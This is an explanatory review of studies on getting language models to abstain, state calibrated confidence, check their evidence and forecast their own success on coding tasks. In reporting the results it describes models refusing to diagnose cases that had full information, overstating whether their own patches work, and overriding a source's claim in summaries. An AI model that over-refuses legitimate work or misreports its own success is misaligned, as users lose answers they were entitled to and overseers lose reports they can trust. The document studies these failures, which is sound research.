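I-CALM, the combined prompt from Zong and colleagues, adds a request for confidence and a list of principles to the announced payoffs. In its main version, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and abstaining earns 0.4. If *p* is the probability of being right, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when *p* − (1 − *p*) > 0.4, or when *p* is above 70%.

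I-CALM was tested on PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many obscure subjects. Here are the results for GPT-5 mini, converted to counts per hundred questions. The last column scores each row with I-CALM's payoffs.

| Method | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 45 | 52 | 3 | −5 |
| Permission to say "I don't know" | 23 | 6 | 71 | 45 |
| I-CALM | 36 | 20 | 44 | 34 |
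| Cutoff on stated confidence | 38 | 18 | 44 | 37 |
| Always abstaining | 0 | 0 | 100 | 40 |

I-CALM produced about 32 fewer wrong answers and about 9 fewer right ones than the plain prompt, which is a good trade for most purposes. Compared with simply permitting the model to abstain, it produced 14 more right answers and 14 more wrong ones, so only half of the extra answers were right. Those answers are worth having only if the user would accept a confidence threshold below 50%, but the payoffs in the prompt imply a threshold of 70%. Under those payoffs, GPT-5 mini would have scored higher by never answering.

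A drawback of permission is that its effect varies greatly between models. With permission, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still answered 70% of the questions, whereas Llama-3-8B answered almost none. On Gemini, permission and I-CALM gave nearly identical coverage and false-answer rates.

To apply a cutoff on stated confidence, the researchers ranked all of the model's answers by confidence, including the best guesses it had to give after abstaining. They then kept the most confident answers, matching the number I-CALM had answered. The cutoff's false-answer rate was slightly lower than I-CALM's on GPT-5 mini (32% against 36%), slightly higher on Gemini (33% against 32%), and clearly higher on Llama-3-8B (57% against 52%).

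Zong and colleagues report that I-CALM improves abstention quality by 28.7% over this cutoff. They measure abstention quality as the share of answers that would have been wrong that the model withholds, minus the share that would have been right that it withholds. The 28.7% is the average of an 8% loss on GPT-5 mini, a 16% gain on Gemini and a 78% gain on Llama-3-8B, a model from 2024. It is therefore weak evidence of what to expect from a strong current model.

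The same measure overstates the improvement over a plain prompt. It is zero for a model that answers everything or nothing, so any prompt that moves a model from 97% coverage to somewhere in the middle will tend to raise it, even if the model is no better at spotting its errors. The ablations, which removed one component at a time, are consistent with this. Removing the payoffs raised GPT-5 mini's coverage from 56% to 76% and its false-answer rate from 36% to 43%. Removing the principles raised them to 68% and 42%. Removing the request for confidence lowered them to 25% and 26%. All the versions tested on GPT-5 mini lay close to a single curve on which more abstention went with fewer false answers, so the components seem mainly to move the model along that curve.

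Changing the scoring affected the model's answers less than it should have. Using the prompt without the principles, the researchers raised the penalty for an error from 1 to 100, which raises the break-even confidence for answering from 70% to above 99%. The false-answer rate went from 41.8% to 42.5%. They then returned the penalty to 1 and gave 40 points for abstaining and 1 for a right answer, so abstaining always scored higher. GPT-5 mini abstained more, but it still answered 68% of the questions it was able to get right.

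### Abstaining more without following the threshold

A prompt can therefore make a model more cautious without making it follow the stated confidence threshold. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) set out to separate these two effects. The study used questions from TriviaQA and PopQA to test 12 checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different stages of training) from four open model families with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

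Moon argues that to follow a stated threshold, a model must have the option to abstain, compare the threshold with a usable estimate of its probability of being right, and act on that estimate. Having the option to abstain could alone be enough to increase abstention.

Moon took the newer wording from Kalai and colleagues and added a line telling the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain". At a confidence threshold of 75%, the line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. The line also raised abstention from 4% to 54% when the prompt had no scoring rule.

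The table shows how abstention changed between thresholds of 50% and 90%, for the average of the 12 checkpoints and for five individual models.

| Model | Rule only | Rule and "I abstain" line |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 checkpoints | 24% → 19% | 93% → 92% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 80% → 68% | 97% → 98% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 8% → 3% | 82% → 78% |
| Phi-4 14B | 17% → 14% | 38% → 41% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% → 19% | 63% → 66% |
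| OLMo 3.1 32B | 66% → 66% | 79% → 80% |

A model that already abstains on 93% of questions has little room to abstain more, but that can't explain why abstention fell as the threshold rose in the column without the line. It also doesn't explain why Phi-4 and Qwen3-14B, which could have abstained much more, changed by only about three points.

Other wording changes also affected abstention more than the threshold number did. Two paraphrases of the rule, both with the 75% threshold, led to abstention rates of 35% and 10%. A line permitting the model to say "I don't know", with no threshold, led to a rate of 55%. These rates depend partly on the grader, a language model that judged whether each reply was an abstention. Under the rule alone, more than a third of the replies it counted as abstentions did not declare one in their first sentence. This uncertainty is small compared with the increase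 from 20% to 91%.

Average rates can hide what happens to individual questions, so Moon also tested consistency. A model that declines a question when it needs to be 50% sure should also decline it when it needs to be 90% sure, unless its belief about the answer changes. Under the rule alone, the checkpoints broke this requirement on an average of 13.5% of questions, and one did so on 40%. The test doesn't identify the cause. A higher threshold might itself change a model's belief, and some reversals could be noise.

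With the "I abstain" line, reversals were rare, occurring on at most 7.6% of questions for any checkpoint. But a model that abstains on nearly every question will easily have few reversals. OLMo 3 7B declined to answer 483 of 500 questions at the 50% threshold. When forced to answer those questions, it got 32% right, so it had withheld about 155 correct answers because of the line.

Poor self-knowledge might explain all this, since a model that cannot estimate its chances of being correct has nothing to compare with the threshold. Moon therefore supplied that estimate in the prompt, along with the model's own answer and the scoring rule, and asked the model whether to give the answer or abstain. At a stated probability of 70%, for example, the model should answer under a 50% threshold and abstain under a 90% one.

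Moon scored the responses so that a model that followed the rule perfectly would get 1 and one that ignored the threshold would get 0. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.04, or 0.18 when the prompt described an unspecified quiz question and showed no actual answer. Some models apparently combined the probability they were given with their own estimate of whether the answer was correct. Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 gave the two about equal weight, so failure to apply the rule doesn't fully explain their low scores. OLMo 3 relied mostly on the supplied probability but still barely responded to the threshold.

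Passing this test didn't guarantee compliance either. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 when Moon supplied the probability, yet its abstention on ordinary questions moved by only three points in the table.

### Larger models respond in part

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the failure may not be limited to small models, even though Moon's largest models had 32 billion parameters and the four frontier models in the SimpleQA test did abstain more at higher thresholds. The study tested ten models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, on expert-level, graduate-level and grade-school questions. The prompt gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and a penalty for errors that ranged from 0.1 to 100. At a penalty of 100, answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 99% confident.

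The models kept answering almost every question, including those on Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-level test on which most of them were usually wrong. Their stated confidence stayed flat as the penalty rose, as it should, because the penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is right. Telling them to use that confidence when deciding whether to abstain made almost no difference.

Wang and colleagues' prompt stated the penalty and left the model to work out the threshold, whereas the prompt in the SimpleQA test stated the threshold itself. A model might be able to compare its confidence with a threshold but not derive the threshold from a penalty. Consistent with this, Moon mentions earlier work in which frontier models chose better when the prompt split the task into answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected value. But the questions and most of the models also differed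 between the two studies, so the wording may not be the whole explanation. A developer who wants a threshold should at least state it as a percentage rather than leave the model to infer it from a penalty.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* provides more direct evidence that models act on their confidence. The researchers first gave four models multiple-choice questions with no way to abstain and recorded the models' confidence in each answer. They then asked the same questions with abstention as a fifth option. Confidence was a far better predictor of which questions a model would decline than the question's difficulty or subject matter.

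For Gemma 3 27B, the researchers also steered the model's confidence directly, using the difference between its average activations on 25 questions it had answered confidently and 25 it had answered hesitantly. Steering toward confidence made the model abstain less, and steering toward hesitation made it abstain more. They left a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions, so the finding covers only models that abstained more often.

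In the last part of the experiment, the prompt told each model to choose an answer, rate its confidence and give the answer only if the rating exceeded a stated threshold. The models abstained more often as the threshold rose, but they did not apply the threshold accurately. According to Moon, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%. The questions had four options, so a blind guess would be right 25% of the time, and a model following the instruction should hardly ever have abstained.

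These results would make sense if models have an internal threshold for declining to answer, and the threshold stated in the prompt has only a loose effect on it. The effect is visible in some large models and close to zero in small ones. Nearly all of this evidence comes from short questions with one correct answer, and none of the tests involved an agent deciding whether its own work was finished.

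### Applying the threshold outside the model

If models are bad at comparing a confidence with a threshold, a few lines of code can do it instead. The developer asks the model for an answer and a confidence, and the program shows the answer only if the confidence is above the threshold *t*. Raising *t* then cannot increase coverage, the share of questions answered.

Wang and colleagues applied this method after the fact to the confidence their models had stated. The scores below are for Humanity's Last Exam at penalties of 10 or more. Each score is divided by one plus the penalty to make them comparable. A model that always abstains scores 0.

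| Model | Model decides | Program decides |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | −0.61 | −0.03 |

All ten models improved, but none reached zero. The program enforces the cutoff but can't correct a confidence that is too high. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, had an average confidence of 89% and an expected calibration error of 0.50.

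Moon corrected the model's confidence before applying the cutoff, using a measure called P(True). The model first answers with no option to abstain. Then, in a fresh conversation, it is given the question and the answer and asked whether the answer is correct. P(True) is the probability it assigns to the reply "True". Moon used questions with known answers to convert these raw values into the accuracy observed at each level. The next table compares this external threshold with the "I abstain" line, averaged over the 12 checkpoints. The last two columns give the score minus the score for always abstaining, with abstention worth *t*.

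| Threshold | Coverage, line | Coverage, external | Accuracy, line | Accuracy, external | Score, line | Score, external |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 46% | 82% | 71% | 0.025 | 0.092 |
| 75% | 9% | 17% | 84% | 82% | 0.008 | 0.012 |
| 90% | 8% | 4% | 81% | 89% | −0.005 | 0.001 |

Unlike the prompt, the external threshold reduced coverage as the required confidence rose. Its score was clearly better than the prompt's only at 50%, where it answered far more questions and its accuracy was still well above 50%. Even there, it scored some way below the 0.237 that a perfect selector would have earned by showing every right answer and no wrong ones. At 75%, the difference in score between the threshold and the prompt was too small to distinguish from chance.

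These figures also overstate how well the method works, because the questions used for the correction came from the same datasets as the test. When Moon fitted the correction on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, whose questions are more obscure, the program answered 29% of them at the 75% threshold and did worse than both always abstaining and the simple "I abstain" line. Fitting the correction on PopQA and applying it to TriviaQA made the program too cautious, which did less harm. Leaving P(True) uncorrected did not solve the problem, since the raw values also scored below always abstaining at 75%.

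A developer therefore needs labeled questions that resemble the real ones. For OLMo 3 7B at the 75% threshold, 100 questions were too few to beat always abstaining, but 200 were enough. P(True) also requires an extra call for every answer and access to the model's token probabilities, which some providers of closed models don't offer. Stated confidence doesn't require token probabilities. Zong and colleagues describe a way to choose a cutoff for stated confidence with a statistical guarantee on the false-answer rate, but it too needs calibration questions representative of those the model will face.

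### Training on stated thresholds

Developers who can retrain a model can also teach it what the thresholds mean. Moon tried this on OLMo 3 7B with about 2,300 TriviaQA questions. Each question appeared in the training examples with a 50% threshold and again with a 90% threshold. The target reply was the model's own answer if its corrected P(True) exceeded the threshold and "I don't know" if it didn't.

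The trained model did not always answer more questions when the confidence threshold was lower. It answered 31% of questions at a threshold of 50%, but only 17% at 30%, a threshold it had not seen in training. At 75%, also unseen, it answered 1% and did no better than always abstaining.

Training on four thresholds instead of two worked better. Coverage fell steadily as the threshold rose, from 64% at 30% to 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%, and almost all of the inconsistent decisions disappeared. The model beat always abstaining at the unseen thresholds of 40% and 60%, though not at 75%. This second version also saw 50% more training examples, and Moon trained it only once, so the extra thresholds may not explain all of the improvement.

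Both versions mostly stopped abstaining when Moon added an unrelated instruction to keep the reply to a few words. At the 75% threshold, coverage rose from 1% to about 93% in the model trained on two thresholds, and the model trained on four also went back to answering 93% of questions. System prompts in deployment may contain dozens of unrelated style instructions, so such a model could start answering questions it should decline without anyone noticing.

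The result also depends on the model. The same two-threshold training raised Qwen2.5-7B's score at the unseen 75% threshold from −0.05 to 0.09, where always abstaining scores 0. Moon also cites a study in which models trained for one penalty each did better than an external threshold when penalties were high. A single model trained to use the penalty given in its prompt responded only weakly to it. With separate models, the developer loses the main convenience of a threshold prompt, which is being able to change the stakes by editing a number.

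## Telling a model to check its evidence before it asserts

A threshold prompt suits a question with one short answer, because the model can be sure or unsure of that answer as a whole. A treatment plan or a report on a day's coding contains many claims, some better supported than others, and one probability for the whole reveals little about any of them. Evidence-sufficiency prompting, which asks the model to list its evidence instead of giving a number, is meant for answers with many claims.

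Suppose a doctor asks what to give a patient with chest pain. The model might list the patient's age and symptoms as available evidence, and note that it lacks an electrocardiogram, a blood test for heart damage and a list of the patient's other medicines. If the available evidence is too little to recommend a treatment, the model requests the missing information and gives only advice that is safe without it.

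The list comes before the answer because each word a model writes depends on the text before it. Once the model has written that there is no electrocardiogram, it should be less likely to give a definite diagnosis.

A model may detect some problems with its evidence and miss others. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports that missing information lowered a model's confidence by about 4.8 points, while conflicting information made no significant difference. Judging whether evidence is sufficient is also hard. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) points out that a model can answer some questions from incomplete evidence by using what it learned in training, while other questions lack the one fact the answer depends on. The paper trains the model so that its confidence follows the available evidence. Answering only when the trained model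 was confident gave fewer wrong answers than any alternative it was compared with.

### A trial on clinical questions

Koyar Afrasyab, a physician, ran the fullest test of an evidence prompt in July 2026. Afrasyab is the study's only author and the founder of Kinvectum AB, the Swedish healthcare consultancy that funded it. The company is not affiliated with the models' developers.

Four models each answered the same 300 clinical questions under two prompts, which gave 1,200 pairs of answers. One prompt told the model to answer "as accurately and safely as possible", and the other added the evidence check. The questions came from three public collections, and most lacked some information. In 572 pairs, Afrasyab had removed clinical details from a physician's question or made them vaguer, and in another 176 the case lacked some test results. Only 164 pairs used diagnostic cases with full information.

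The outcome was unsafe overconfidence, which meant giving a definitive diagnosis, treatment or plan based on insufficient or contradictory information, without stating the uncertainty or asking for what was missing. A separate model, GPT-5.4-nano, classified each answer by whether it fitted that description.

By this measure, the evidence prompt cut unsafe overconfidence from 49.3% to 24.7%. It turned 348 unsafe answers into safe ones and 52 safe answers into unsafe ones. The reduction ranged from 43 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8 to 6 for Grok 4.3, which had little room to improve because it started at 12%. Two rewordings of the prompt worked about as well as the original on Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

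Most answers that became safe did so because the model asked for particular tests or history, or openly declined to diagnose. Vague hedging was rare. Across all answers, requests for missing information rose from 11% to 64%, and recommendations of potentially harmful treatment fell from 13% to 3%.

The models were much worse at naming what was missing. The judge found that they did so in 19% of answers, up from 8%. Even if all of those answers came from the 748 pairs with details or test results removed, the models identified the missing evidence in only about 31% of those pairs. An evidence prompt can therefore make a model ask for more information, but not necessarily the information it needs.

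### What the headings do and what the instruction does

The evidence prompt makes the model write under four headings: evidence present, evidence missing, sufficiency judgment and answer. A judge might reward those headings because they look careful. Afrasyab tested for this using two control prompts that kept the headings but changed the instruction, with 480 answers per prompt.

| Prompt | Unsafe overconfidence |
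|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 46.7% |
| Headings, with no instruction to abstain or commit | 37.7% |
| Headings and an instruction to abstain if evidence is insufficient | 22.9% |
| Headings and an order to commit to a definitive answer | 79.8% |

The headings alone lowered the rate by 9.0 points, and the instruction to abstain lowered it by another 14.8, so about three fifths of the benefit came from telling the model that it could withhold a conclusion. Ordering the model to commit more than doubled the rate found with the headings alone, and potentially harmful treatment recommendations rose from 10% to 31%.

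This shows that the judge did not simply reward the headings, and that another line in a prompt could easily undo the evidence check. A developer who asks for an evidence list but elsewhere demands a clear recommendation every time may get an answer that looks careful but is more reckless than one with no list.

### The cost in correct diagnoses

A model that never commits to a diagnosis would score perfectly on unsafe overconfidence. Afrasyab therefore also counted correct diagnoses in 330 pairs of answers to complete cases, which contained enough information for a diagnosis. The models diagnosed 80.3% of these cases correctly with the standard prompt and 50.3% with the evidence prompt. Abstentions rose from 12.7% to 46.4%.

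If the remaining answers were wrong diagnoses, errors fell from about 7 per hundred cases to about 3. The models lost about eight correct diagnoses for each wrong one they avoided. When they did give a diagnosis, the error rate fell only from 8% to 6%. As with I-CALM, much of the effect was a general increase in caution.

Most of the pooled loss of 30 points came from Gemini 3.5 Flash, which fell 58 points, from 75% to 17%, because it abstained on 82% of the cases that it had enough information to diagnose. GPT-5.5 lost 2 points, Claude Opus 4.8 lost 7 and Grok 4.3 lost 10. The plain average of the four losses is 19 points, and the pooled loss can be 30 only if Gemini supplied at least two fifths of the pairs. A developer could use this prompt with GPT-5.5 and lose almost no diagnoses, but it would make Gemini 3.5 Flash nearly useless for the task.

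These losses also come from a language model's scoring, here GPT-5.4-mini's, which no clinician has checked. Scoring errors could change the size of the losses but are unlikely to explain the wide gap between Gemini and GPT-5.5.

### How much the effect depends on the judge

When Claude Sonnet 5 scored the same 1,200 pairs with the same instructions, the reduction in unsafe overconfidence was 13.1 points instead of 24.7. Over a larger set of 3,534 answers, the other judge, GPT-5.4-nano, rated 1,147 unsafe that Sonnet rated safe, and the reverse happened 15 times.

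Clinicians agreed with Sonnet over GPT-5.4-nano. Three physicians rated 120 answers without knowing which model or prompt had produced them. The majority found 6.7% of the answers unsafe, whereas GPT-5.4-nano had flagged 44%. In another set, two physicians reviewed 46 answers on which the two judges disagreed, and they agreed with Sonnet every time. Afrasyab excluded a third physician's ratings of that set because they looked automated, with near-identical explanations on 79 of 90 answers.

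Those two sets contained too few unsafe answers to show how many the first judge missed. A third set, chosen to include more of them, had 66 answers that the physicians could rate. The judge flagged all six answers that most physicians called unsafe, but also 45% of the safe ones.

False alarms were evidently less common under the evidence prompt. If the judge had still flagged 45% of safe answers, it would have flagged at least 45% of all answers, but it flagged only 24.7%. Some of the measured improvement is therefore probably a drop in false alarms, which exaggerates the benefit because clinicians would have accepted the wrongly flagged answers anyway.

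The physicians' ratings also put a rough limit on the benefit. If each prompt produced half of the 120 answers they rated, and all eight unsafe answers came from the standard prompt, about 13% of that prompt's answers were unsafe. The reduction in that sample was therefore at most about 13 percentage points. The relative reduction could still be large, but eight unsafe answers are too few to measure it.

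The results on complete cases are another reason to distrust the first judge. Under the standard prompt, it rated 64% of answers to complete cases as unsafely overconfident, compared with 54.5% of answers to cases with test results removed. A sound measure should have given a lower rate for complete cases, since a definitive diagnosis is easier to justify when nothing is missing. Afrasyab's two definitions of the outcome may have contributed to this. Under one, an answer is unsafe if it neither states its uncertainty nor asks for missing information. Under the other, an answer appears to count as unsafe if it omits just one of these.

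On these complete cases, the evidence prompt lowered the first judge's rate by only 6.7 points, which could be chance. Afrasyab concludes that the prompt acts mainly when information is missing. But abstention on complete cases rose by 34 points in the accuracy test, so the prompt clearly changed the models' behavior on those cases too, especially Gemini's.

The choice of judge mattered even more when the evidence conflicted. In a further test, a model rewrote one finding in each complete case to contradict the rest, for example by adding a pathology report with the opposite result. The evidence prompt cut unsafe overconfidence by 19.3 points with GPT-5.4-nano as the judge and by 5.5 with Sonnet. Gemini appeared to get worse when GPT-5.4-nano judged it and better when Sonnet did.

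### Warnings about false information

An evidence list helps with missing facts, but a question can also contain false ones. Omar, Sorin and colleagues wrote 300 short patient cases, each with one invented detail, for *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable* (2025). HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info* gives two examples, a lab test called "serum neurostatin" and a symptom called "cardiac spiral sign". The researchers counted it as a hallucination if a model elaborated on the invented detail.

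A cautionary prompt lowered the average rate across six models from 66% to 44%. GPT-4o did best, falling from 53% to 23%. Setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model choose its most probable words, brought no significant improvement. A follow-up, *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025), found that without a warning, GPT-5 accepted the invented detail in 65% of runs, more often than GPT-4o. With a warning, it did so in 7.67%.

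False assumptions in patients' questions seem harder to handle. *MedRedFlag* (2026) tested a prompt that told GPT-5 to identify any false or unsupported assumptions before responding. The share of replies that addressed the false assumption fell from 88% to 85%, and the share that accommodated it fell from 73% to 72%. The two starting figures add up to 161%, so at least 61% of replies without the prompt did both. Even when the researchers gave GPT-5 a list of the false assumptions, 60% of its replies accommodated them.

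In that test, GPT-5's main difficulty was carrying a correction through to the rest of the answer. That may also be why a warning helped so much with invented details. A model that recognizes "serum neurostatin" as unknown can leave it out, but it has to change the whole answer when a patient asks how to manage a treatment they should not be having.

Misleading advice can also come from a professional. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) gave models 61 published hospital cases, a clinician's proposed diagnoses and next steps, and instructions to do their own analysis. The misleading version of the clinician's input left out the correct diagnosis and included next steps that could harm the patient but that an inexperienced clinician might plausibly suggest.

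The researchers tested two cautions, separately and together. One was a system prompt describing the user as an inexperienced clinician. The other was a statement of doubt, beginning "I am not confident in my reasoning", placed before the clinician's reasoning. Without either caution, misleading advice reduced the share of GPT-5's lists that included the correct diagnosis from 75.5% to 65.1%. Each caution alone, and the two together, closed that gap. They also reversed the smaller losses of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash.

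When the clinician's list contained the correct diagnosis, the models gained a lot from seeing it, and the cautions did not reduce that gain. This is a useful check for side effects, although a model could do well on it by copying the list. The cautions did less to improve the models' choice of leading diagnosis. After misleading advice, they helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 put the correct diagnosis first more often but helped the other two models little or not at all.

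The cautions reduced harmful next steps less when the potential harm was severe. Lopez and colleagues ran each model on every case 20 times and counted the harmful suggestions it made in at least two runs. The cautions cut the rate of these suggestions by more than 60% when the potential harm was mild or moderate, but by less than 25% when the suggestion could cause severe harm or death. However, they nearly eliminated the severe suggestions that a model made in more than half of its runs.

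GPT-5 was the most resistant model. Without a caution, it repeated 40.7% of the potentially fatal suggestions at least once. With a caution, it repeated between 37.0% and 51.9%, depending on the version of the caution. These percentages are consistent with a set of 27 suggestions, so the largest increase would be from 11 to 14, which may be noise. Even so, the cautions did not reliably protect against the most dangerous advice.

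### General warnings and permission to stop

The least specific cautions tell a model that something may be missing but don't ask it to look for anything. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) added increasingly strong notes to 500 medical exam questions. The strongest warned that the information might be insufficient and ended, "If uncertain, answer cautiously." GPT-5's accuracy stayed between 82% and 84%, and its average confidence fell only from 81% to 80%.

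The researchers conclude that such notes do not meaningfully improve a model's behavior, though their results for two older models are somewhat better than this suggests. The share of questions answered wrongly with high confidence fell from 18.0% to 13.0% for GPT-4o and from 24.8% to 16.2% for GPT-4o-mini. The notes were false and nothing had been removed from the questions, so a model was often right to ignore the warning and keep its answer.

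In a second experiment, Tahermazandarani and colleagues replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5 chose this option only 19.2% of the time, about half as often as GPT-4o. The label was not quite accurate, because the question was complete and only the correct option was missing. Still, GPT-5's average confidence fell to 69%, and it made far fewer confident errors than GPT-4o (18.6% against 42.8%), so it apparently detected a problem but usually chose one of the other options anyway.

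Permission to stop only partly solves the problem when a model must act as well as answer. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) gave models acting as robots instructions they should not have carried out as given. With the default prompt, two models abstained only 18.2% and 15.4% of the time. Adding an explicit policy on abstention and an example of each kind of situation that called for it raised the rates substantially, but the models still often acted confidently on uncertain or invented grounds.

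### When an instruction to be faithful backfires

A developer can also tell a model to assert only what its source supports. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, tested such an instruction on documents that models tend to disagree with. They wrote 940 pairs of documents. The documents in each pair were identical except for the main claim, which agreed with models' beliefs in one document and conflicted with them in the other. The model had to summarize each document in one sentence.

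A summary counted as faithful if it reported the claim as written, without weakening, correcting or reversing it. A faithful summary could include a separate note that the claim might be false. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was faithful to only 66.7% of the documents with conflicting claims.

The added instruction told the model to report only what the document stated and not to add "your own knowledge, opinion, or judgment". The median improvement over fifteen models was 8.8 percentage points, and GPT-4o improved by 17.5. Five models got worse, including Tulu 3 8B, which lost 5.2 points, and Gemma 3 12B, which lost 6.6.

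Gemma's faithfulness on socially sensitive documents fell by 26.3 points because the instruction banned disclaimers, which count as the model's own judgment. Without the instruction, Gemma had often reported the source's claim and then added a disclaimer, which was faithful to the source and open about the disagreement. A safer instruction would ask the model to report the source's claim and state any doubts separately.

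Making a model reason before it reports doesn't always help either. Zahraei and colleagues also told models to think step by step about what each document claimed before summarizing it. Claude's faithfulness to conflicting documents then fell to 10.3%. In its reasoning, it usually argued that the source was misinformation and used this to justify not reporting the claim. Writing out an assessment can do harm when the task is to convey what someone else wrote, even though it helps a doctor who wants to know whether the evidence supports a diagnosis.

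### The effects side by side

The table below gives the main results as changes in an unwanted behavior, so a negative change is an improvement. Absolute changes are in percentage points.

| Trial and unwanted behavior | Baseline | Absolute change | Relative change | Cost or side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afrasyab, unsafe overconfidence, four models | 49.3% | −24.7 | −50% | Correct diagnoses −30 points |
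| Same, Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.3% | −43.0 | −74% | Correct diagnoses −7 points |
| Same, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.7% | −30.0 | −37% | Correct diagnoses −58 points |
| Same, GPT-5.5 | 46.3% | −19.3 | −42% | Correct diagnoses −2 points |
| Same, Grok 4.3 | 12.0% | −6.3 | −53% | Correct diagnoses −10 points |
| Omar and colleagues, invented details, six models | 66% | −22 | −33% | Every case had an invented detail |
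| Omar and colleagues, invented details, GPT-5 | 65% | −57 | −88% | Every case had an invented detail |
| *MedRedFlag*, false assumptions accommodated, GPT-5 | 73% | −1 | −1% | Assumptions addressed −3 points |
| Lopez and colleagues, mildly harmful advice repeated | 53.1% | −32.4 | −61% | Benefit of expert advice kept |
| Same, potentially fatal advice repeated | 29.6% | −6.1 | −21% | Benefit of expert advice kept |
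| Tahermazandarani and colleagues, confident errors, GPT-4o | 18.0% | −5.0 | −28% | Accuracy +2 points |
| Same, GPT-5 | 3.4% | −0.6 | −18% | Accuracy +1 point |
| Zahraei and colleagues, unfaithful summaries, 15 models | Varies | −8.8 (median) | Varies | Five models became less faithful |

The rows measure different behaviors, so the sizes of the changes don't show which prompt works best. The figures for unsafe overconfidence in Afrasyab's trial come from the first judge, GPT-5.4-nano. With Sonnet as the judge, the absolute change in the first row would be −13.1.

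Prompts that warn of a specific danger, such as an invented detail or an unsure colleague, mostly did better than a general note that something might be missing, but they also had an easier test. Every case in the invented-detail trials contained a fabrication, so a model that distrusted any unfamiliar term would have scored perfectly. In a hospital, the same model might dismiss a real finding because it was rare. Measuring how often that happens would require a test that includes real but unusual findings.

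## Confidence in work that takes many steps

Most of the tests so far asked a model a question it could answer in one reply. An agent that finishes a long task makes a different kind of claim, "I have done the task", and that claim depends on every step it took.

Small risks add up over many steps. If a task takes 50 steps, each with a 98% chance of going right, and a single mistake ruins the result, the task succeeds only 36% of the time. An agent could be perfectly calibrated about each step and still be badly overconfident if it reports 98% confidence in the final result. Real agents can repair some mistakes, so their odds may be better.

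At each step, the agent also reads a record of its previous reasoning and actions, where a guess can look just like a fact. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026) describes a "spiral of hallucination", in which an early mistake enters the record and influences every later step.

Whether an agent's claim is true usually depends on facts outside the conversation, such as whether a database shows that a refund went through or how a program behaves after a patch. The agent can find out only by checking, and its final message may not show whether it did.

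### Forecasts before, during and after a coding task

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested how well models forecast success on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software changes that usually span several files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the patches. A second instance of the same model then estimated the chance of success.

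Before the work began, the estimator could read the task and the existing code. During the work, it saw the agent's progress after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. Afterward, it saw the finished patch and could browse the changed code. It could never run the code or its tests.

| Model | Actual success | Estimate before | Estimate at 75% of steps | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 47% | 73% |
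| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 17% | 61% |

The drop in confidence during the work mostly did not indicate whether a run would succeed. Claude's estimates fell by an average of 46 points in runs that succeeded and 38 points in runs that failed, so a developer who stopped runs when confidence dropped would have stopped good ones at least as readily as bad ones. Gemini was a partial exception, with its AUROC rising from 0.49 at the first checkpoint to 0.64 at the last.

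Seeing the finished patch did not clearly help either. For all three models, AUROC was slightly higher for confidence given before the work than after it (0.62 against 0.58 for GPT, 0.53 against 0.51 for Gemini and 0.64 against 0.55 for Claude). With only 100 tasks, none of these differences is statistically significant. In Kale's results on single questions, by contrast, confidence was usually more accurate after the answer.

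For a task involving a dark-mode setting in the web browser qutebrowser, the first estimator gave 45% because the agent would have to know the setting's exact internal name. The estimator that saw the patch called its logic sound and gave 82%, but the patch failed. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch draws attention to how the code looks and away from what made the task hard.

Bias toward its own work does not fully explain a model's overconfidence. In a smaller test on 25 tasks, GPT was more confident on average in its own patches (74%) than in Gemini's (51%), but Gemini was more confident in GPT's patches (91%) than in its own (72%).

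### Asking for bugs

The reviewer's estimates were best calibrated when the prompt included instructions to look for edge cases, failure modes and gaps before estimating how likely the patch was to be correct. The standard prompt contained only the request for an estimate.

A task on OpenLibrary, an online book catalog, shows the difference. The patch was supposed to make a new identifier appear in search results. The standard reviewer saw that the patch added the identifier to the list of fields to fetch, and put its confidence in the patch at 85%. The reviewer looking for bugs followed the data further and found that a later function would drop the identifier before it reached the user. It put its confidence at 25%, and the patch did fail.

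| Model | ECE, standard → bug search | AUROC, standard → bug search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.42 → 0.30 | 0.58 → 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.66 → 0.53 | 0.51 → 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.24 | 0.55 → 0.64 |

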